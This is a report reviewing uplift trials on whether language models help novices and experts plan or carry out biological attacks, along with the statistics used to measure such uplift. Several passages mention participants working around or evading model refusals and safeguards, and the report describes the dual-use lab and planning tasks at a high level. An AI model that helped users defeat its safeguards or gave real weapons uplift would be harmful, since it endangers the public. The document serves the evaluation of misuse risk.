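# Will the misuse risks of text-only AI models grow?

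## What is a text-only model, and what does uplift measure?

Large language models are programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to answer questions, explain procedures, write code and hold conversations. The same abilities might also help someone build a biological weapon, defraud strangers or break into a computer network. Researchers who study this risk often ask how much better people do at a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for one, when they can consult a model. In biology, the first studies found little gain over an internet search. Whether that is still true, and will remain so, depends a good deal on what counts as a text-only model and what counts as a gain.

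### A way of using a model

A text-only model is a generative model that people use only through written prompts and answers, without tools, images, sound or the ability to act. In 2026 the phrase describes a way of using a model more than a class of products. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the system around it. In its example, GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Someone who types a question into such a system with web access off and gets a written reply is using a text-only model, but not if they upload a photograph or let the system search the web.

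A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers still counts as text-only. So does a model that writes code, as long as a person copies the code and runs it. In text-only use, a person has to carry out any actions the model suggests and type in any observations it needs.

Uplift studies do not always test text-only models. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run such experiments or were running them. They found that participants typically receive a model inside a larger product, with its own hidden instructions, safety filters and plug-ins. One interviewee, who was designing a cybersecurity study, noticed that the public models could run code, and later that the same model had begun to refuse many more requests. A result from a study like that applies to one product during a particular period of months,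 and may not carry over to text alone.

### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with a stated baseline, usually the internet alone. The standard way to measure it is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers divide volunteers by lot into two groups, give one group the model and the other (the control group) only the baseline resources, set both the same task, and count who succeeds. If *p*₁ is the success rate with the model and *p*₀ the rate in the control group, there are two natural ways to express the result:

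risk ratio = *p*₁ / *p*₀

difference in percentage points = 100 × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

("Risk" in "risk ratio" is a statistician's word for the probability of an outcome. Here the outcome is success at the task, so a high ratio need not mean much danger.)

Suppose that 5 people in 100 finish a hard task with the internet alone and 10 in 100 finish it with a model. The risk ratio is 2, meaning that the model doubles the chance of success, but the difference is 5 percentage points and 90 people in 100 still fail. Suppose also that on an easier task, 60 in 100 succeed without the model and 80 with it. The ratio is lower, at 1.33, but the model produces 20 extra successes per 100 people, four times as many as on the hard task. Ranking the two results by ratio therefore gives the wrong order if what matters is how many more people can do the task.

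*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends the ratio as the main measure, partly because it has no units and so can be compared between different tasks. Such comparisons are less useful than they seem, because the ratio's maximum depends on the control group's success rate, *p*₀. Since no success rate can exceed 100%, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*p*₀. The paper suggests, as an example, that studies should be large enough to detect a ratio of 5, but no model can produce that ratio if more than a fifth of the control group succeeds.

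At the opposite end of the scale, when nobody in the control group succeeds, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues say this result calls for the highest scrutiny, since the model may have made an incapable person capable. That reasoning is sound for true success rates, but many studies have had only a handful of people in each group. If the true success rate without a model is 5%, a control group of ten will have no successes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), and a single success in the other group then makes the ratio infinite by luck. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends reporting every effect in its original units with a confidence interval, the range of values that the data leave plausible.

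Many published figures for "uplift" compare average scores rather than risks. In the table of past studies that Vaccaro and colleagues compiled, most of the ratios divide one group's average score by another's, such as points for a written plan or a rating of its viability. A rise from 20 points to 40 is a ratio of 2, but if a plan needs 80 points to work, there may still be no one in either group with a workable plan.

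The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to the *Principles and Guidelines*, the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for one model version's improvement over another, measured without human participants. Paskov and colleagues add that "human uplift study" is a misnomer, because some such studies find no improvement.

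### Capability, uplift and risk

Capability is what a model can do by itself, such as answer exam questions about virology. Uplift is what a person gains from using the model. Risk also depends on how many people try to do harm, how often they succeed and how bad the result is.

To keep the first two apart, Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to include people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Researchers tend to leave out the model-only condition, but without it nobody can tell whether a participant used the model well or simply passed on its answer. Researchers can also use it to check whether performance is lost when people use the model, as it would be if the model solved 80% of the problems in a test alone but people with access to it solved only 40%.

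Capability can therefore rise without raising uplift if users do not know what to ask, cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, or are stuck on a step that no written answer will fix. Uplift can also rise with no change in the model. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected a complete newcomer to generative AI to gain little from it, but thought the same person might succeed at the task after six months of practice. This makes a trial hard to use as a forecast, because its result depends on both the model and its users' habits in the year it was run.

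As for risk, *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for the continual monitoring of AI risk, follows common practice in defining it as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, and points out that on this definition risk is not a property of a model in isolation. For misuse, a rough version is enough:

risk = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

An uplift study provides evidence about the second factor, and usually about only part of it. An attack takes several steps, and if a later step nearly always fails, even a large improvement in planning barely raises the overall chance of success.

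The number of attempted attacks depends on more than how many people have the skill. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine a year, according to *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) from the AI news outlet Transformer. Yet the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, remain the deadliest biological attack in the country's modern history. Many people have had much of the skill, and hardly any of them wanted to use it for an attack. This is reassuring about experts, but less reassuring about the larger and different population to which a good text model might spread the skill.

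A chatbot can also increase the number of attempts without providing any uplift. Sandbrink (2023) argues in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that a chatbot that makes a weapon seem achievable may encourage people to try to make one, especially people with no laboratory experience, who tend to underestimate the difficulty. He cites al-Qaeda as a precedent, since it began to pursue anthrax seriously only after American officials spoke publicly about the danger of bioterrorism. Most such attempts would fail, but the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts.

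Because of the third factor, a ratio alone cannot measure risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates this by comparing heart attacks with shark attacks. If each killed 5% more people, the rise in heart attack deaths would be far worse, because heart attacks are so much more common. Similarly, a model that doubles the success rate of a petty fraud has the same risk ratio as one that doubles the success rate of a deliberate epidemic, even though the epidemic would do far more harm.

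### Who is using the model

A threat actor is a person, group or state that wants to cause harm and might use a model to do so. The differences between threat actors matter because a model can help only by supplying what its user lacks. A novice has little or no training in the field, and so lacks the facts, the vocabulary, the judgment to recognize a hopeless plan, and tacit knowledge, which is the practical know-how that people gain by doing and find hard to put into words. Text can supply the facts quickly, but experiments are needed to determine how much of the rest it can supply.

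A trained individual, such as someone with a biology degree, could get more out of the same model than a novice does, because they already know what to ask, can recognise a wrong answer, and may need help only outside their own speciality. Sandbrink's main historical case suggests this. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, also tried to make biological weapons, under a virologist with a doctorate. He had written protocols but still failed, in Sandbrink's view most likely because he lacked tacit knowledge, and an assistant that could troubleshoot might have got him further.

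An expert team can answer most textbook questions itself, so a text-only model would mainly save it time. States can hire experts, but their secret weapons programmes have struggled, among other problems, to coordinate large teams and pass on knowledge under secrecy. A chatbot does little to solve those problems. Sandbrink expects language models to lower barriers for every kind of actor without much raising the worst harm that the most capable can do. He sees that greater harm as a risk from biological design tools, which are specialised AI models that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological structures. Not everyone accepts this division, and Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mostly makes existing experts more efficient or enables people who previously knew little.

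In cybersecurity, where there are far more incidents to learn from, analysts have begun to model each kind of attacker separately. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) sorts attackers into numbered tiers and pairs each tier with typical crimes, from phishing at the lowest to ransomware against a small company at the third. It estimates the risk for each pairing first without AI, then with it.

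The participants in uplift trials are students, professionals or scientists, whose motives and constraints differ from those of an attacker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most laboratory studies will use college students, who are likely to be well motivated and already familiar with AI. The trials measure uplift for these participants, so applying the results to a lone extremist or a government laboratory requires a further guess.

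### Compared with what?

Every figure for uplift also depends on what the control group had. As one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said, "it's always relative to something". In 2023 it was easy to picture an internet-only control group as people with a search engine and web pages. Today the search engine may answer with text from a language model, and language models wrote some of the web pages. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that this exposes the control group to the AI help that the trial is supposed to withhold, and suggests that researchers may want to block certain search engines or websites. It adds that control participants can use a commercial chatbot at home, whereas patients in a drug trial can seldom get the drug outside the trial.

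Companies deciding whether to release a model often compare it instead with models already on the market or with their own previous version. To see how this affects measured uplift, suppose that three models appear one after another, and each adds 5 successes per 100 people on the hard task from the earlier example.

| What people have | Success rate | Risk ratio against the internet of 2023 | Risk ratio against the previous row |
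|---|---|---|---|
| Internet of 2023 | 5% | – | – |
| First model | 10% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second model | 15% | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Third model | 20% | 4.0 | 1.3 |

The problem seems to be fading if measured by the last column, but it has grown with every release if measured by the column beside it. A trial of the third model against today's internet would give yet another result. If AI answers in ordinary search results have since raised the control group to 12%, the ratio would be about 1.7.

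A moving baseline, which compares a new model with what is already available, is the right comparison for a decision about a single release. If an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and alter, merely repeats what is already cheap and easy to get, withholding it prevents very little, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts its added risk as minimal. But the comparison works badly as a rule for a whole industry. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how each model can look safe next to the last one while the total risk climbs to an unacceptable level, and finds that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the use of a moving baseline a slippery slope for open-weight releases. A company can also excuse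 its own lax standards by saying it expects its competitors to be lax.

To tell whether help from text-only models is growing, researchers need a fixed baseline, and the natural one is the internet before chatbots. That baseline gets harder to reconstruct each year. Researchers can block websites, but they cannot easily find volunteers who have never learned anything from a chatbot. A comparison with 2023 also becomes less like the choice a real attacker faces. So when a new trial finds little uplift over the internet, the model may help very little, or the control group may already have had much of the same help.

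### The claim

This report examines the claim that uplift from text is low now and will rise. Either half of the claim could be wrong on its own. The first could already be out of date, since Bengio and colleagues observe that the early studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and became outdated quickly as models improved. Uplift could also be low for novices but not for trained people, or low in laboratory work but not in fraud. The second half predicts that people will gain more from text, which better models do not guarantee, because written advice may not help with some steps or safeguards may block it. Even if both halves are right, the size of the danger also depends on how many people try and how much harm a success would do.

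## How much do text models help people plan and answer expert questions?

The judgement that text models give would-be attackers little help rests largely on two experiments published in early 2024. Both compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet, and neither found a statistically significant difference. But the models dated from 2023, and the trials were too small to rule out a moderate effect. More recent trials have found much larger gains on written work, but plans for the hardest tasks still contain serious errors.

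### The early trials

In the RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked twelve teams of three researchers to play non-state attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. Three teams worked on each of four fictional scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had a language model, either LLM A or LLM B, as the study calls them. A typical team had a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

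Eight experts marked the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), four of them for the biology and four for the operational side. The final score, which the study calls viability, was the geometric mean of the two marks:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This penalises a plan that is strong on only one side. One team with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, so its viability score was 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

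The teams without a model averaged 3.52 and the teams with one averaged 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 64% of the time. No plan reached 7, where the "satisfactory" part of the scale begins. But the control group had only four teams, and the published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. For these teams and these models, it is therefore very unlikely that a model would turn a bad plan into a good one, but a useful improvement is still possible.

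Differences between teams mattered more than access to a model. Mouton and colleagues added three teams, all with models, to one scenario. Two of them had operational experience but hardly any knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all fifteen. The third team, whose members were skilled at getting past models' safeguards, came first with a score of 5.24, but according to its chat logs and interviews, its biology was strong because members had read academic papers carefully. Its plan also did not go through the final round of marking, which lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Since no inexperienced team worked without a model, the study cannot show how much a model helps a novice.

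Refusals also affected the result. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, and its users went back to ordinary web searches. LLM B answered more freely, but its users lost time checking its answers and working around its safeguards. The trial therefore measured the models and their safeguards together, and the same models might have helped more without refusals.

The second trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), largely removed this complication for its experts. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students with at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 alongside the internet. GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools, so this is one of the few trials of a strictly text-only model. The experts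 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the public version.

Participants had up to five hours for five written tasks, which covered the stages of creating a biological threat from the first idea to release. Graders who did not know which answers came from model users marked them out of 10. The results were small gains:

| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
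|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (all the key steps are there) | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness (the details needed for those steps are there) | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, because no correction would have been needed. The sample was also small. With 25 people in each group, a single one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is about 0.7 standard deviations or more, and with the correction it would have to be larger still. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". It also questioned whether the usual significance tests suit this kind of work, since they mainly limit false alarms, and missing a real danger could do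 far more harm.

In the table, experts gained more from the model than students did, but the trial cannot show whether the difference came from expertise, refusals or chance. The two groups used different versions of the model. About 10% of the students' conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% of the experts', and some students spent a lot of time trying to get round the safeguards.

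### Larger gains in 2025

Models from 2025 produced a different result. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which the AI company Anthropic gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Anthropic's model, Claude, with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. People who used Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, averaged 2.53 times the control group's score, according to the system card, the technical report Anthropic publishes with each model. Their plans also had substantially fewer critical failures.

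The figure of 2.53 compares average marks, not the number of workable plans, and it implies that the control group averaged less than 40%. The lower number of critical failures is more informative, because a single one may make a plan unworkable even if the plan earns good marks elsewhere.

Anthropic presents its trial as an update to the RAND result and attributes the difference to improvements in models since 2023. That probably explains much of it, but the trials also differed in ways that would tend to produce a bigger gain in Anthropic's. In the RAND trial, Mouton and colleagues studied teams that usually included someone who knew biology, and the models often refused to help. Anthropic studied non-experts, who have more to learn from a model, and gave them a version without safeguards. Its figure therefore measures how much Opus 4 could help without safeguards, which is more than an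 ordinary customer would have got from the public version.

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a similar jump in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Non-experts who used a language model were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol as those who had only the internet. This is a true risk ratio, so about four-fifths or more of the internet-only group must have failed. Feasibility is also a more demanding standard than a higher score, but a protocol covers only one part of the laboratory work. The report also found that models had overtaken doctoral-level experts at troubleshooting experiments.

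### Novices on eight sets of tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested a much wider range of written work. ("In silico" means done on a computer.) The researchers came mainly from Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with backgrounds such as English, film and psychology, answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one long coding task, either with or without models.

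The eight task sets covered subjects such as troubleshooting in virology, handling human pathogens, molecular biology and controlling simulated laboratory robots. Time limits ran from 1.5 to 13 hours. In the control condition, participants could search the web but had to avoid Google's AI answers. In the AI condition, they could consult several leading models of mid-2025 and compare the answers. They could also use Gemini Deep Research, a Google system that searches the web and writes a report. They did so in 37.5% of the tasks, so the trial measured somewhat more than text-only use.

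Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Their adjusted estimates put accuracy at about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which is a ratio of about 3.5. The two figures differ because the interval is for an odds ratio, which divides successes by failures in each group before comparing them:

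odds ratio = [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)]

Here *p*₁ is again the success rate with a model and *p*₀ the rate without one. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the corresponding risk ratio. The absolute gain was about 12 percentage points, and novices with models still got more than four-fifths of the work wrong.

Scores were this low partly because the marking was strict. Many of the questions list between four and ten statements and ask for every true one, so someone guessing at random would have at most a 1 in 16 chance of being right. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of such questions about troubleshooting experiments, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On a similar set about human pathogens, the scores were 10.4% and 41.3%. People with models also scored higher on a second measure that gave partial credit.

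Four of the task sets had scores from experts who used the internet but no models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of these, including virology, where the experts scored 22.2%, and human pathogens, where they scored 31.0%. The experts did better in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had up to 90 minutes for each question while the experts had 15 to 30. But the extra time can't fully explain the result, because novices without models also had up to 90 minutes and did far worse than the experts.

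On most task sets, the best model working alone did better than people with access to models. In molecular biology it scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices who could consult it. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that others rejected correct answers or failed to ask for them. An adversary who learned to use the models well might narrow that gap. People beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, by 27.8% to 21.1%, but this exception is weak because a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online.

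A long virology exercise was the only task set on which models did not raise scores. Participants scored 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. Everyone had received the scientific paper the exercise depended on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this made the exercise test reading rather than the ability to find the right source. If they are right, models help novices largely by finding and selecting information, and help less when someone already has the key document. This evidence is tentative, because only about 15 people did the exercise and their instructions left out one required part.

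The safeguards seem to have done little to hinder participants. Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models gave no sign of difficulty in overcoming the safeguards. That figure comes from an automated reading of participants' written notes. Someone who met a refusal may have tried another model without mentioning it, so the figure is better evidence that refusals seldom stopped people than that refusals were rare.

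### The errors that remain

A novice's plan may be unworkable even after a large gain, so trials with experts come closer to showing whether models can help produce a workable plan. Anthropic ran several for Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners, largely because the model is skilled at hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) rates the risk that the model, with safeguards in place, will help people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". *Section 2*, an independent online summary of the card's risk evaluations, gives the main results.

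In one trial, participants wrote a detailed virology protocol. Those who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. None of them produced a complete protocol. According to *Section 2*, average scores ranged from 0.27 out of 1 in the control group to 0.68 for an "agentic" Mythos Preview. An agent is a model connected to tools and run in a loop, so the top score reflects more than text-only use.

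The results for the two older models are odd, because users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than users of Opus 4.5, yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls it an upgrade on Opus 4.5 in almost all cases. Either the trial was too noisy to separate neighbouring models, or a model that is better in general can be a worse guide to a particular task. Either way, a single comparison between two releases is weak evidence about the trend.

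In a second trial, participants wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. Anthropic also had a dozen or more specialists question the model at length. Their median rating of its help was 2 on a scale up to 4, meaning a "force multiplier" that saves meaningful time but does not consistently produce new insights. Mythos Preview had trouble telling workable approaches from unworkable ones and tended to favour needlessly complicated designs. Experts can correct for these faults, at least within their own speciality, but novices may not notice them.

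The finding that nobody wrote a complete protocol seems to conflict with the AI Security Institute's result that non-experts wrote feasible ones. The tasks and the graders' standards differed, and both strongly affect whether participants are judged to have succeeded.

Average error counts can also hide how close people are to succeeding. Suppose that critical errors occur independently of one another, at an average of *m* per protocol, and that a single one is enough to make the protocol fail. The chance of a protocol with no critical errors is then e^(−*m*), where e is about 2.718:

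| Average critical errors per protocol | Protocols with none |
|---|---|
| 6.6 (Opus 4.6) | 0.1% |
| 4.3 (Mythos Preview) | 1.4% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 37% |

Under these assumptions, reducing errors from 6.6 to 4.3 produces about one more usable protocol per hundred attempts, while the smaller reduction from 2 to 1 produces 23 more. Real errors are not independent, because some participants are much better than others, so a few people might succeed earlier than the table implies. But participants in trials could keep failing through several improvements in the models and then start to succeed fairly suddenly. If no one produces a complete protocol in one trial, that is therefore weak evidence about the next model.

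### Why a better plan is still not an attack

"Low uplift" was a fair, if uncertain, summary of how much the models of 2023 helped people with written work. It no longer fits novices using models from 2025 onwards, which help them answer several times as many expert questions correctly and write clearly better plans. It fits experts on the hardest tasks better, since Mythos Preview saved them time and was associated with fewer errors but did not lead to complete protocols. There is much less evidence about people in between, such as biology graduates without a doctorate. The main trial of that group, by OpenAI, used a 2023 model with its safeguards on.

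Even a large gain in planning or knowledge would give an attacker only part of what they need. Mouton and colleagues scored plans without considering whether anyone could carry out the laboratory work, which they expected to be harder than the planning. They also cite a terrorism database that lists only 36 attacks with biological weapons, with a median death toll of zero, among more than 200,000 attacks over 50 years. OpenAI found that step-by-step instructions and troubleshooting tips for dangerous work were already easy to find online. If information had been the main obstacle, the internet should have led to more attacks. OpenAI concluded that a lack of laboratory access and of expertise in fields such as microbiology was more likely to hold people back.

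That argument is strongest when people lack equipment or materials. It is weaker when they lack expertise, because a model can supply a document and also explain it, adapt it to the user's situation and suggest why something went wrong. The troubleshooting scores show that models have become good at this in written tests. Anthropic makes a similar case, but concedes that its written trials are imperfect stand-ins for situations that also depend on tacit knowledge, materials and persistence.

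A user must also know which answers to trust. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were 100% confident. A confident mistake in a written test only lowers the score a little, but in a laboratory it could waste weeks of work or injure the user. A failed experiment might also reveal the mistake and give the user something to ask the model about. Written trials leave out both effects, so they could either overstate or understate how much a model helps in practice.

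## How much do text models help people at the laboratory bench?

Few researchers have tested whether help with written work carries over to a wet lab, where people handle biological or chemical material. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial so far, followed 153 novices through eight weeks of laboratory work. Those who had language models were no more likely to complete the main tasks than those who had only the internet.

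The reason for that result matters more to a forecast than the result does. If the models gave bad advice, better models should help more, but if the advice was good and the novices could not carry it out, better models may change little.

### A pilot with ten people

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a small pilot run by Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no wet-lab experience tried to put a gene into common laboratory bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with o1 completed the three-day procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. That is a risk ratio of 3, but with groups this small, chance alone would favour the model group by at least as much about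 a quarter of the time.

The results after a second attempt are harder to use. By then, four of the five o1 users had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three of five, but it reports one success on the first attempt and one more on the second, which makes two. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, so neither group's total shows what novices could do without that help.

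The Los Alamos researchers call their results consistent with uplift but do not claim to have measured it. They say participants differ too much in aptitude and motivation for a small trial to produce firm statistics, and recommend that such studies focus on how a model helps or hinders people. Some o1 users, for example, said its long answers slowed them down.

### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial of 153 novices in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. Active Site then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the control group, including the AI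 answers in search results.

Participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions. The three core tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to keep human cells alive and growing (cell culture), join pieces of DNA into two specified molecules (molecular cloning), and get cells to make a harmless virus (virus production). The other two were a warm-up in measuring tiny volumes of liquid and an exercise in measuring RNA.

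For each task, participants received a goal but no instructions. They had to find a procedure, choose the right materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try as often as they liked, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

The model group could switch freely between the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including models released during the trial. The models ran without safety classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, so those filters cannot explain a lack of help. Participants could also upload images, and about 60% of the model group did, so the trial was not strictly text-only.

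Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with models and five without. The rates for the separate tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a shorter account of the trial.

| Task | Succeeded with models | Succeeded with the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
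| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

For the core tasks together, the risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the chance of success by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio to about 1.2. Fewer people succeeded than the researchers or outside forecasters had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

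Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, a step they had not planned in advance. The model allows for differences in difficulty between tasks and in skill between participants. It also treats the effects of AI on different tasks as related, so data from a task with many successes help to estimate the effect on a task with few. With this model, they estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, provided that the statistical model is right.) The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 86%.

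If 10 in 100 novices complete a task with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.42 would mean that about 14 in 100 complete it with a model as well, and the top of the interval would mean about 26. This is fairly good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices like these. The evidence for a modest benefit is weaker, because the interval includes a ratio of 1, or no effect, and the analysis was post hoc.

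The clearest sign of help was in cell culture. The gap of 14 percentage points in success rates just missed statistical significance, but people with model access also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with access succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. That gap is statistically significant only without a correction for the number of tests.

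Many people who failed a task still completed part of it, and the model group did better here too. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in molecular cloning. These 21 results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones. The estimated probability that models helped people get further ranges from 81% to 96%, depending on the task.

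A novice attacker's chance of success could be lower or higher than these completion rates. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and worked on separate, partly simplified tasks, whereas an attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and join the steps into one project. But an attacker could also take longer than eight weeks, work more than four hours a day and ask other people for help.

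### Did the advice fail, or the hands?

The results for the separate tasks do not fit well with the natural explanation that the models knew the answers and the novices lacked the manual skill. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, which people usually count as tacit knowledge. Yet more than half of the control group managed it, and it was the task on which models seemed to help most. Molecular cloning includes a step in which people use a computer to choose the right pieces of DNA and a way to join them. A good model should be especially useful for that step, but slightly fewer people with models than without completed the task.

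The chat transcripts suggest that bad advice was one reason. The models gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning they often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but took about as long to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, says in the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often give answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

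The models may also have helped less partly because of how people used them. In an essay for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, another senior author, suggests that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well.

The data give this idea little direct support, since people who used the models more did no better at cell culture. But people who struggle may turn to a model more often, which would hide a real benefit. Over the eight weeks, model users came to think the models had helped them less, while the control group grew more confident that models would have helped.

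Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the transcripts and laboratory notebooks to find out where people had gone wrong in the cloning task. In the original records, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested any materials had asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have failed at the bench rather than in choosing materials.

But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, with the right ones among them, and had then used the wrong ones. They counted again, this time by what each person had used in their last attempt:

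| Stage of the cloning task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

By this count, 31 of the 60 could not have succeeded in their last attempt, however good their lab skills were. Of the 29 who could have, 12 (41%) did.

A simple calculation shows how much the new count matters for the forecast. Success at the task requires a workable approach and the ability to carry it out, so

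success rate = *a* × *h*

where *a* is the share of people with a workable approach and *h* is the share of those people who then succeed at the bench. Suppose that a perfect model had given all 60 people a workable approach. With the original count, *h* is 12/56, or 21%, and about 13 people would have succeeded, only one more than in the actual trial. With the new count, *h* is 12/29, and about 25 would have succeeded. That is 32% of the whole model group, compared with 18% of the control group, for a risk ratio of about 1.8.

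The figure of 25 is probably too high. The 29 people who found a workable approach may have been more careful or more able than the rest. If so, the others would have done worse at the bench even with perfect advice. This is why Rodriguez and colleagues say only that success at the hands-on step could be "as high as 41%". That estimate is also imprecise because it rests on only 12 successes among 29 people, which gives a conventional 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 59%.

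Judging people by their last attempt could mislead in either direction. Someone might have started with the right pieces, failed because of poor technique and then switched to the wrong ones, in which case the new count records a failure of technique as a failure of planning. Someone else might have found the right approach only in the final days, too late to correct a mistake in the lab work.

A wrong choice also does not prove that a model was to blame, because the participant may have left out a vital detail, ignored good advice or misread it. The transcripts show that the models frequently gave wrong advice, but the counts in the table cover only people with models. The counts alone cannot show whether the models led people into mistakes or just failed to prevent mistakes that novices would have made anyway. The control group's similar success rate fits the second possibility better.

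Rodriguez and colleagues also knew, in hindsight, the right answer and which errors had caused failure. They chose this part of the cloning task partly because they expected models could do it, so it is a favourable case for the view that better advice would have helped.

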